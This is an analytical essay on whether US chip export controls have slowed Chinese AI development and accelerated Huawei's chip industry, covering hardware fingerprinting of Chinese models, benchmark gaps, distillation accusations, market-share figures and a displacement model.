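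Training then changes nearly all of these numbers, but a few stay the same, such as those for rare symbols that never appeared in the training text. Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI* (2026) reports that DePue tried about six trillion combinations of seed and chip to find the ones that reproduced the unchanged numbers. He found matches with Blackwell chips for six models that four companies had released since April, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.

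He also checked some results on real chips. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, he selected 469 rows of numbers, of which a B300 reproduced 445 exactly and an H100 reproduced none. For the older DeepSeek-V3, the H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values and the B300 failed, according to *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). This fits DeepSeek's statement that it trained V3 on H800s, which are Hopper chips like the H100. The method was also right about all 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, as Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* reports.

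This is strong evidence that someone set up these models on Blackwells. An AMD chip with unusual settings could leave the same pattern, but DePue ruled that out for V4-Flash and thinks it very unlikely for the others. The AMD chip would also have needed a US licence. Outside checks are incomplete. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the findings, but he doesn't name them, and by mid-November the published data did not cover V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro.

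Setting up a model takes very little time, and a developer could do it on one chip and train on others. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) quotes the assessment that the finding "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". The inference is reasonable because developers normally set up a model on the cluster that will train it.

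The traces don't show where the chips were either. Mahadik (2026) points out in *How Nvidia’s export-banned Blackwell chips are showing up in Chinese AI models* that Chinese companies could legally rent Blackwells in countries such as Malaysia when they trained these models. DePue's findings therefore support the US official's claim about the kind of chip DeepSeek used, but not the claim about Inner Mongolia.

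The latest models DePue tested from Alibaba, Tencent, Zhipu, Xiaomi and StepFun still matched Hopper chips, not Blackwells. The method can't distinguish an H800 from an H100 or an H200, so it doesn't show whether those companies bought their chips legally.

DePue also estimated how many Blackwells the companies needed, though he has little confidence in the figures. He got about 12,000 for the five largest runs, including 4,500 for Kimi K3 and 3,000 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with each run lasting two to three months. That equals about 27,000 H100s, or 1% of the compute Chinese firms had in early 2026. Modest smuggling or renting could supply that much. The American rule of November 2026 would apply to clusters of this size if the chips are abroad, since even 3,000 Blackwells are about nine times its threshold.

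### The cost of training without Nvidia

Training a model like Kimi K3, one of China's best, on Huawei chips would probably take tens of thousands of them for weeks or months. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion for each token. Moonshot hasn't said how much text it trained K3 on, but if it used 35 trillion tokens, as LongCat did, the initial training would take a little over 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days for such a run, with a range of 33 to 146 days depending on efficiency and failures. To finish in 30 days, a developer would need about 81,000 Ascends. In theory, 50,000 GB300s could do it in five days.

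A six-week delay would not matter much if it happened only once, but the large experiments before the final run would also take several times as long. The final run may account for a fifth or less of the computing that goes into a model.

The extra cost depends on Huawei's prices. DePue assumed about $70,000 per Blackwell, including the equipment around it. If it takes eight to ten Ascends to match one Blackwell in training, each Ascend and its equipment must cost no more than $7,000 to $8,750 to be as cheap. For inference, where it takes three to five Ascends, the limit is $14,000 to $23,000. Huawei has little reason to charge as little as the lower figures while it can sell every chip it has memory for.

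Huawei's Ascend chips are further behind Nvidia's in energy efficiency for training than for inference. In Huawei's large systems, 16,000 Ascends draw about 23 megawatts, or 1.4 kilowatts each. A GB300 in a full rack draws about 2 kilowatts, but matching it in training takes several Ascends, which together draw six or seven times as much power. For inference, the 950DT uses about as much energy per token as the GB300, while the older 910C uses three times as much. China can probably afford the electricity even for training. A cluster of 50,000 Ascends would use about 85 million kilowatt-hours in 49 days, which would cost about $6 million at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.

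Chips are the scarcest input. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham think a developer could build a model like K3 mostly on Chinese hardware if it had 50,000 to 100,000 chips of the 950 series for much of a year, including time for experiments and later training. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 320,000 950DTs in 2026, so one such project would use between a sixth and a third of them, and those chips could not run models for users in the meantime.

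## Have the controls slowed Chinese AI?

The controls have probably slowed Chinese AI, though by less than a year for the best models. They seem to have done more to limit how many people Chinese companies can serve and how many experiments their researchers can run. Both effects are hard to measure because nobody can observe what would have happened if China had kept buying Nvidia's best chips after 2022.

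### What would count as evidence

If the best Chinese model were six months behind the best American one, that gap alone would not show whether the controls had slowed Chinese AI. Supporters of restriction can cite the gap as proof that the controls work, and opponents can cite its small size as proof that they don't, but both claims depend on how large the gap would have been without controls. Chinese developers might have caught up, or they might have been six months behind anyway for lack of money.

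The gap between Chinese and American models does limit how large the effect could be. If Chinese developers would at best have caught up with American ones without the controls, the controls can't have set them back by more than that gap. A three-year setback would mean that China's best models would otherwise be far ahead of those in the United States.

Comparing Chinese AI before and after the controls doesn't help much in judging their effect. The first rule came out less than two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so there is hardly any earlier race to compare with. Nvidia could also sell China slightly weakened versions of its best chips until October 2023, and Chinese companies still use them.

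Direct signs of a shortage are more useful. For example, H200 server prices in mainland China tripled in the year to October 2026, which suggests that buyers had money but couldn't find enough chips. A developer's complaint about chips is better evidence if making it hurts the developer, and a delay is better evidence if it mainly affects the companies that relied on the supply Washington cut off.

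### How far behind are the best Chinese models?

Since 2023, every leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has been American. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, according to Epoch AI, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The index combines many tests into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same set of results to estimate how hard each test is and how capable each model is, so a good score on a hard test counts for more.

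The gap between the best American and Chinese models varies a lot because Chinese progress comes in jumps. Alibaba's Qwen3 scored 145 in July 2025, and models that Moonshot and DeepSeek released that November and December scored about the same. The best American score rose from about 147 to 154 in the meantime. China therefore appeared to be falling behind in December, then catching up after Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026.

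The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and assumes that:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − capability))

It then finds the model capabilities and task difficulties that best fit the results, and converts capability to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek-V4-Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. That difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4-Pro has an even chance of solving. V4-Pro was roughly as good as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

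DeepSeek's own results put V4-Pro only about two months behind. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On a mathematics contest for high-school students, V4-Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so that test can no longer separate them. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI has not published PortBench, so developers can't train for it, but outsiders can't check it either.

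CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also writes the export controls. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI has a political agenda, and notes that its chart showed a widening gap while an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a steady one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, and its next report was more favorable to China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this model, released in June by the Chinese developer Zhipu (also called Z.ai), matched an American model from six months earlier. In cybersecurity it matched one from four months earlier. NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute put the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025.

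The measures disagree most about Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated a preliminary ECI score of 155.5, which put K3 between two American models from 4.4 and 5.3 months earlier. The same calculation on the Artificial Analysis index gave a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of that index, and K3 is unusually good at both. The Decoder reported that K3 took first place in a ranking of models on building web pages, but scored about 39% on the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, while some American models came close to 90%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by British and American government testers, also found K3 well below the newest models at cyberattacks.

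| Chinese model | Release | Measure | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | CAISI, five fields | 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, overall | 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | CAISI, cybersecurity | 4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | ECI, estimate by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Artificial Analysis, calculation by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The widely quoted claim that Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts the gap at 2.7%. This percentage can't be converted into a time lag, and it shrinks when both countries' models approach full marks on easy tests. The AI Index also warns that benchmarks have become less reliable.

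American developers have since pulled away again. Kimi K3 fell from third place in the Artificial Analysis ranking in July to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). In November its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on that index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its method by then, so these scores can't be compared with July's. Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) also cites Epoch AI for a gap of six to seven months between Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, which is about the average since 2023. Even David Sacks, who defended selling chips to China, put the American lead at six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026).

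The gap is larger than it looks in months, partly because a month now brings more progress. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed ones by 8 points on its index, or only four months. It also calculates that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, 8 points would take seven months, so the leading models must have been improving much faster.

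The other is that American companies don't release everything they have. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview, a model well ahead of K3, in February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The usual measure of the gap is how long ago American models were as good as today's best Chinese one. The gap is longer if we measure how long Chinese developers will take to match today's best American model. Based on the trend for Chinese models as a whole, scaling01 expected them to match Mythos Preview in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement.

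The controls could have delayed China's best models by at most four months to a year, depending on the measure.

### What Chinese developers say about chips

eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026) reports that several leading Chinese researchers described a shortage of compute at a conference in Beijing in January 2026. Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, said American labs had ten to a hundred times as much compute and were using much of it for next-generation research. At Chinese companies, he said, "we are stretched to the limit just from meeting daily demand". Tang Jie, Zhipu's chief scientist, said the gap might be widening because American labs were holding back their best models.

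Lin Junyang had some reason to exaggerate, since the head of a model team wants more chips from his company. Tang had less reason to, because Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong that same month, and a founder doesn't usually tell new investors that the competition may be getting further ahead. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief scientist, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company in three to five years could be Chinese. He agreed that China needed better chipmaking, but said its researchers were also unwilling to take risks on new ideas, which better chips wouldn't change.

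The November 2026 rule on renting chips abroad prompted much more specific warnings. Tencent told investors that a future generation of its Hunyuan model could take longer to develop. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for building data centres. The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back* reports both statements, along with an analyst's remark that buyers such as DeepSeek are waiting more than a year for the latest chips. I would not expect executives to invent warnings of lower growth, which is bad for a share price, though they may like being able to blame Washington if a model is late. Tencent and Alibaba were both describing what might happen, not a delay that had already occurred.

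The most detailed account comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. Moonshot released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July. It usually takes six months between major releases, but expects to take 12 or more if it loses all its overseas compute, so Kimi K4 might not arrive until around the middle of 2027. One source said the capacity available in China could not make up the difference. People close to Moonshot might want to alarm Beijing into letting more H200s in, but the company has also been looking for compute in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers about training on their processors, which suggests the shortage is real.

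DeepSeek's failed attempt to train R2 on Huawei chips is the best example of a delay so far. A company with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips would have had little commercial reason to try Huawei's.

China's own controls also contribute to the shortage. In November, Beijing was keeping about 600,000 H200s out of the mainland, equal to roughly 13% of the compute that Chinese firms were expected to have by the end of the year. Chinese developers' reports that they can't get chips therefore reflect both American and Chinese controls.

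### Why the gap isn't larger

Based on compute alone, Chinese models should be much further behind. The Institute for Progress estimated that, without chip sales or smuggling, the United States would add 21 times as much compute as China in 2026. The compute used in leading training runs takes about two years to grow that much, yet the measured gap between American and Chinese models is roughly four months to a year. Something else must be helping Chinese developers, and if that help could stop, the small gap is poor evidence that they can do without the chips.

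Chinese developers have still obtained restricted chips through smuggling and by renting them abroad. Six recent Chinese models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, show signs that their developers used Blackwell chips. The quality of these models is therefore weak evidence of what Chinese developers could do under controls that worked.

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, is another part of the explanation for Chinese AI progress. Anthropic said in September that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation by Chinese developers, including Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu. OpenAI has made similar accusations against people associated with Moonshot. On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency also accused Chinese developers of distillation. Moonshot said in July that the gains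 in its K3 model came from its own changes to the architecture.

The American companies gain if Washington treats their Chinese competitors as copyists, so their claims alone aren't enough evidence. The delay to GLM-5.5, Zhipu's next large model, is better evidence because it comes from the Chinese side. Zhipu had planned to release the model in November, and one of Reuters' sources attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. Reuters also reported that Moonshot has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because Anthropic's and OpenAI's have become harder to use. If the safeguards did slow Chinese companies down, copying must have been making a significant difference.

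Distillation can't replace a large training run, though. If each of those 200 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens, the total would be 400 billion, about 1% of the text Meituan used to pre-train LongCat-2.0. That is a lot of data for post-training but very little for pre-training. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution similarly told Lin that safeguards against distillation will affect Chinese developers' intermediate releases first, while limits on renting chips will greatly affect the pre-training of their flagship models.

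K3's uneven results fit this explanation. It does best at coding, which post-training can improve a lot, and worst at research mathematics. The blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model "somewhat distilled" and further behind in pre-training than in post-training. But Moonshot may have focused on coding because customers pay for it.

Skill also explains some of Chinese developers' progress. *GLM-5.3*, from the open-models newsletter Interconnects, argues that Zhipu's good scores are real and reflect its ability and long experience, although the model is probably narrower than its best American rivals. Chinese developers also have an easier task because American developers have already shown which ideas work. Both points are consistent with the controls having an effect, since skilled researchers would presumably have done more with more chips.

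### Is the problem money instead of chips?

Chinese AI companies also have much less money than American ones. Private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to Stanford's report. Those figures overstate the gap, because they evidently omit much of what Chinese internet companies invest in their own businesses. Alibaba alone planned to spend about $18 billion a year on data centres. But Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies also earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

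A shortage of chips seems to limit the largest Chinese companies more than a shortage of money. Buyers have bid up the price of H200 servers, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered $35 billion of workstation cards. It is less clear which shortage limits start-ups more. An analyst at Hutong Research told The Straits Times that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, at about $8 million, is too expensive for smaller developers.

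The shortages of chips and capital also worsen each other. A company that can't serve more users can't earn more from them, and investors will pay for fewer data centres if there are no good chips to put in them. Some of China's shortage of capital therefore probably results from the controls. No one knows how much, because Chinese developers also limit their own revenue by charging low prices and giving many of their models away.

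### The best model and everyone else's

Limiting a country's total compute is a poor way to stop one developer from training a good model. Will DePue roughly estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on about 4,500 Blackwells. That equals some 10,000 H100s, or less than half a percent of the compute Chinese firms had at the start of 2026. A determined developer can usually find that many chips, even if it has to run fewer experiments first.

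Serving AI to hundreds of millions of people takes a lot of compute, and China has much less than the United States. Of the AI compute sold since 2022, about 72% is in the United States and about 10% is in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI. China has about four times as many people, so the United States has roughly 30 times as much compute per person. American data centres serve much of the rest of the world, and Chinese firms rent chips abroad, so the difference in what users get is smaller, though still much larger than a six-month gap in model quality would suggest. Epoch also estimates that Huawei's AI data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the largest in the world.

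Serving users also takes chips away from research, as Lin Junyang's complaint shows. A company whose model becomes popular has to choose between disappointing its customers and delaying its next model. The controls may therefore slow the development of the best models mainly through this tradeoff.

This makes it hard to accept Jensen Huang's claim that China already has all the chips it needs. Nvidia had 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, by Hutong Research's estimate, and Chinese companies have kept trying to buy more. If they had enough chips, they would not be paying triple for servers or renting them in Malaysia. The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that four years of controls have not kept Chinese developers from releasing models that are usually within about eight months of the best American ones. There is no clear sign that the gap has grown as the rules have tightened.

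### A better test in 2027

None of the measurements above compares Chinese developers with similar developers not subject to the controls. An econometric study would need such a comparison group, and there isn't an obvious one. The controls covered every Chinese developer at once, and American developers differ from Chinese ones in funding, customers and much else.

The November 2026 rule comes closer to an experiment because it affects some companies more than others. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told Lin that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on Nvidia chips in overseas data centres, while other developers train on both Nvidia and Chinese hardware. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei. If the rule slows development, the time between major releases should grow more at Moonshot than at DeepSeek, and Moonshot's models should lose more ground.

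Even that comparison will be hard to interpret. It covers only a handful of companies, each with perhaps two major releases a year. American safeguards against distillation tightened at about the same time, and they affect Moonshot and Zhipu too. If Moonshot starts buying Chinese chips, DeepSeek may have to wait longer for them, which would make the rule's effect look smaller than it is. Companies can also hide a delay by releasing something else. Zhipu released GLM-5.4 in November, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, while the 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 was still unfinished. The comparison therefore has to include how good each model is and which chips its developer used, as well as release dates.

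## Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

The controls on Nvidia's chips probably helped Huawei improve its software, and they brought it customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. There is little sign that they have increased the number of AI chips China makes, because Huawei already sells every chip it can get the supplies to build. Separate controls on memory and chip-making machines have limited production.

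Jensen Huang is the best-known supporter of the opposite view. In 2025 he told investors that "shielding Chinese chipmakers from U.S. competition only strengthens them abroad", The Korea Times reports, and in spring 2026 he said American policy had "already largely backfired". He argues that Huawei gets the orders Nvidia can't take, which give it the money and user feedback to develop a product it could not otherwise have built.

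### What Huawei gained

Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). The forecast is based on orders it has already received, including from Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Those three have also tried to buy millions of Nvidia's workstation cards, so they are unlikely to be choosing Huawei out of preference. The price of Huawei's Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. Huawei can earn more per chip when its main competitor is absent, so it may have gained money for research even if it has not shipped more chips.

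The gains in software are easier to trace to the controls. Huawei released CANN in 2018 and opened its code to outside developers in August 2025. It now reportedly has more than four million developers, though we can't tell from that figure how many do serious work on Ascend chips. Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive* reports that Huawei's Ascend cloud service grew from 321 to 1,714 customers in the year to August 2025.

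DeepSeek matters more than most of those customers. It gave Huawei, but not Nvidia or AMD, early access to its V4 model so that Huawei's engineers could tune their software for it. In autumn 2026 it released tools meant to make Ascend chips easier for other developers to use, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*. DeepSeek also plans to run its models on at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia*. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make twice that many in 2026.

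Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers' work with Huawei could become a feedback loop like the one that made Nvidia's software good. Demanding customers push the chips to their limits, and Huawei fixes what breaks and learns early what the next models will need. Because Chinese developers publish much of their work anyway, they may share more with Huawei than closed American developers would with a supplier. Epoch AI names the shortage of compute and the export controls among the causes of this collaboration. It also says Huawei's CANN software is still years behind Nvidia's CUDA, and that Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can.

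Chinese chip shares rose sharply in August 2025 after DeepSeek mentioned a number format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Cambricon briefly had the highest share price on the mainland exchanges, ahead of the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai. A high share price makes it cheaper for a chip designer to raise money. Huang cited the record years of Chinese chip companies as evidence for his case.

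### Is Nvidia's share of the Chinese market zero, 34% or 55%?

Published figures for Nvidia's market share in China seem to contradict each other, though supporters of engagement often cite its collapse. Huang said in spring 2026 that "in China, we have now dropped to zero". Tom's Hardware cites an estimate by the research firm Bernstein that Nvidia had 66% of the market in 2024 and could fall to roughly 8%. Hutong Research, quoted in The Straits Times, put the share at 55% in 2025. The research firm IDC put it at 34% for the first half of 2026, according to The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026).

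Much of the disagreement disappears once we ask what each figure counts:

| Nvidia's share | Whose figure | Period | What it seems to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | Bernstein | 2024 | AI graphics processors, while Nvidia could sell the H20 freely |
| 55% | Hutong Research | 2025 | AI chips over the whole year, including the months before Washington stopped H20 sales |
| 34% | IDC | January to June 2026 | Accelerators shipped, with a weak chip counting as much as a strong one |
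| Zero | Huang | Spring 2026 | Current sales of data-centre chips that Washington restricts |
| About 8% | Bernstein | "Coming years" | A forecast that assumes continued pressure from both governments |

Huang's zero and IDC's 34% are the hardest figures to reconcile, because they cover some of the same months. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia accelerators, but the first H200s did not reach Chinese customers until August. IDC did not specify which products it counted or whether it included smuggled chips. The most likely explanation is that many of the 678,000 were weaker cards that Nvidia could sell without a licence. If so, Nvidia had about a third of the market by number of chips but a much smaller share by computing power.

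Huawei shipped 572,000 accelerators in the same period, or 28% of the total. In September its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said he thought Ascend's share was now larger than Nvidia's, but Huawei gave no data, according to Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre*. His claim was not true of the first half of the year by IDC's count, though it could still be true by revenue or computing power.

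IDC's figures also show that Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips, while Huawei's rose by at most 270,000. Smaller Chinese chipmakers grew too, and the total number of accelerators shipped in China increased by about 5%. Chinese companies therefore replaced the missing Nvidia chips in number, but this doesn't show that they made more chips because Nvidia shipped fewer. If buyers were already taking all they could produce, their shipments would have risen anyway.

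Judging by revenue, Huawei seems to have picked up only part of the business Nvidia lost. Nvidia's H20 sales fell by $4 billion in one quarter of 2025, while Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow by $4.5 billion in all of 2026. Chinese companies rented or smuggled some of the compute they could no longer buy legally, and presumably went without some of it.

Huang exaggerated when he said Washington has handed Huawei a $50 billion market. The $50 billion was his estimate of what Nvidia could earn in China in 2025 if it could sell competitive products there, and he expected the market to grow by about 50% a year. Morgan Stanley expects a much smaller market than that growth rate implies, worth $67 billion in 2030, according to Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia*. But it expects Chinese companies to have 86% of that market by then, up from less than half in 2025.

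### China's plans are older than the controls

China was trying to replace foreign chips well before October 2022. In 2014 the government set up a national fund to invest in chip companies, the same fund whose head called for more spending after the ZTE ban. In 2015 it published Made in China 2025, an industrial plan to replace imported technology, including chips. Huawei launched its Ascend line of AI chips in 2018, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Bold AI Bet Aims to Fill Nvidia's Void in China* (2025). Chinese companies could still buy any Nvidia chip at that time.

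These dates show that the controls did not start China's effort, but they could still have sped it up. The US had also given China reasons to hurry before 2022, by banning sales to ZTE and then cutting Huawei off from TSMC. Some of the urgency that people now attribute to the chip controls probably came from those earlier measures.

Beijing also reserves customers for Chinese chipmakers regardless of what Washington allows. In December 2025, IFP predicted that Beijing would keep doing so through procurement rules and limits on foreign chips in critical infrastructure, but expected it not to restrict the H200 because China had nothing as good. But in 2026 Beijing kept most H200s out and told technology companies to use Nvidia's chips only in their operations abroad, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026).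 Bernstein's forecast of 8% assumes that China will push domestic suppliers to meet up to 80% of demand. Beijing is therefore at least partly responsible for the "protected home market" that Huang blames on Washington.

Huang could reply that Beijing adopted these measures because of the controls, and some evidence supports this. ServerNews, citing The Register, reports that Beijing began urgently trying to move companies to Chinese chips after Washington blocked the H20 in 2025, and that permission for the H200 then came too late. Xu gives a similar reason for Huawei's strategy. "We can't be at the mercy of others forever," he said in September, complaining that Americans offer to sell a chip one day and refuse the next. He would accept somewhat worse technology for a reliable supply.

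Xu's remark supports the claim that the controls made China more determined, but it is a poor argument for selling chips now. He went on to say that the Chinese government, Chinese industry and Huawei should all aim for complete self-sufficiency in chips. Another licence from Washington would not change his mind, because Washington could withdraw it. A scholar who advises the Chinese government on AI told The Straits Times that he and his colleagues saw the latest curbs as "giving us a window period to grow ourselves". People who think this way will use that period to grow whether American or Chinese controls create it.

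So the controls may well have sped up China's chip industry, but lifting them wouldn't necessarily slow it down.

### Chip controls and equipment controls pull in opposite directions

The controls include policies with different effects on Huawei. Banning Nvidia's chips increases demand for Huawei's Ascend chips, while banning chip-making machines, foreign memory and production at TSMC reduces the number and quality of Ascends that Huawei can make. Washington has done both since 2022, so Huawei's sales figures reflect the combined effect.

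The limits on production seem to matter more at present. Xu said Huawei could not meet even Chinese demand, so it was restricting its sales abroad. SMIC is running at 98% of capacity, according to a Maybank analyst quoted in The Straits Times. More orders also can't shorten production time by much. JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months to manufacture and package, while TSMC needs about three months for similar chips.

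SMIC has still become better at making Ascends on its older machines. *Silent Saboteurs*, a study by the research firm Rhodium Group (Goujon, Reynolds and Larsen 2025), cites a Financial Times report that the share of working dies rose from 20% to 40% within about a year. The study adds that TSMC and Samsung both briefly used the multi-pass method that SMIC uses.

Part of that improvement may have depended on foreign help. In 2022 Washington made American toolmakers withdraw their engineers from China's advanced factories. Dutch and Japanese toolmakers had to withdraw only staff who held American passports, and in early 2025 their governments still allowed them to service machines already in China. These companies defended the servicing with an argument like Huang's. If they left, they said, Chinese engineers trained on the machines would take over the work, and China would need foreign toolmakers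 less.

The worry that controls speed up China's own industry is reasonable for servicing, but less so for the most advanced machines. Epoch AI expects that China won't have its own version of those machines until after 2030, and that SMIC won't get past chips of about the 5-nanometre class before the end of the decade. Denying a country a product it can't replace for many years hurts it a lot, even if the denial also makes it try harder.

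Memory shows both effects. When the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in December 2024, Huawei's Ascend chips depended entirely on Korean supplies, according to Goujon and colleagues. News of the plan had leaked six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile. But the rule also gave CXMT a customer, because Huawei could no longer rely on buying HBM from Korea. Epoch AI uses SemiAnalysis estimates that the number of wafers CXMT starts processing into HBM each month will rise from 5,000 at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028.

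CXMT's expansion is good evidence that controls can create a domestic industry, but weaker evidence against restricting Nvidia's chips, because Huawei would need Chinese memory even if Nvidia could sell freely in China. The ban on Nvidia's chips does add to the incentive to make memory in China, since it increases demand for Huawei's Ascend chips and the memory they use.

The chip factories are expanding too. SMIC aims to increase its most advanced production fivefold within two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, and Huawei is adding plants of its own. Strong demand presumably makes these investments easier to justify. Meeting the companies' production goals will depend on getting the necessary chipmaking machines.

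Without any of these controls, Huawei could have had its chips made at TSMC and bought its memory in Korea. It would have faced more competition from Nvidia, but its own chips would have been much better. Overall, the controls have almost certainly reduced the amount of AI compute China makes. Huang's argument works only against the limits on Nvidia.

### How much Chinese output would American sales displace?

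To judge that part, we need to know how much Chinese production would be lost if Nvidia sold more. This is displacement, meaning the amount of Chinese chip output that is lost, now or later, for each unit of American compute sold to China:

displacement = (Chinese output without sales − Chinese output with sales) ÷ American compute sold

If displacement is 0, every chip Nvidia sells to China adds fully to China's total compute. If it is 1, China loses one unit of compute from Huawei for each unit it gains from Nvidia, so the total stays the same. Sales reduce the total only if displacement is above 1.

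Selling Nvidia chips to China can't slow Huawei's growth straight away, because Huawei sells all the chips it can make, so Nvidia's chips replace almost none of its sales. They could replace more later. Huawei might earn less per chip, get less help with its software, and find investors and suppliers less willing to expand. Because growth compounds, a modest loss each year can add up to a large one.

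This illustration uses invented growth rates. Suppose that under restriction China produces 0.88 million H100e in the first year, Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei in 2026, and that output grows by 60% a year. Under engagement, Nvidia sells China one million H100e every year, and the competition cuts the growth of Chinese output to 30%. The last column assumes the sales don't affect Chinese growth. Totals are cumulative from the first year, in millions of H100e.

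| Year | Restriction | Sales, Chinese growth falls to 30% | Sales, Chinese growth stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| 2 | 2.29 | 4.02 | 4.29 |
| 3 | 4.54 | 6.51 | 7.54 |
| 4 | 8.15 | 9.44 | 12.15 |
| 5 | 13.91 | 12.96 | 18.91 |

If chip sales cut the annual growth of China's own output from 60% to 30%, China has more total compute than it would without them for the first four years, and less from the fifth. Over four years it buys 4 million H100e and loses 2.7 million of its own output, so displacement (output lost per H100e bought) is about 0.7. Over five years it buys 5 million and loses 5.95 million, and displacement rises to 1.2. If growth stays at 60%, displacement is 0 and China always has more compute with sales.

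The result depends heavily on how much sales slow the growth of China's output. For China to be behind by the fifth year, sales would have to cut that growth from 60% to about 36% or less. If growth fell only to 50%, China would stay ahead until the seventh year. Even in the case most favourable to engagement, China has extra compute at first and falls behind only later.

### Which of these assumptions are realistic?

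The starting figure is reasonable, though it leaves out Huawei's smaller Chinese competitors. One million H100-equivalents a year is far more than Beijing has let in. Washington approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, so one million is close to what American policy might have allowed if China had cooperated.

Growth of 60% matches Huawei's expected increase in revenue, but computing power may be growing more slowly. Epoch AI thinks Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. If all of them had been 910Cs, they would have had the computing power of about 620,000 Nvidia H100s, and output measured this way would be rising by a little over 40% in 2026. Some were weaker chips, which makes the 2025 total lower and the true growth rate probably higher.

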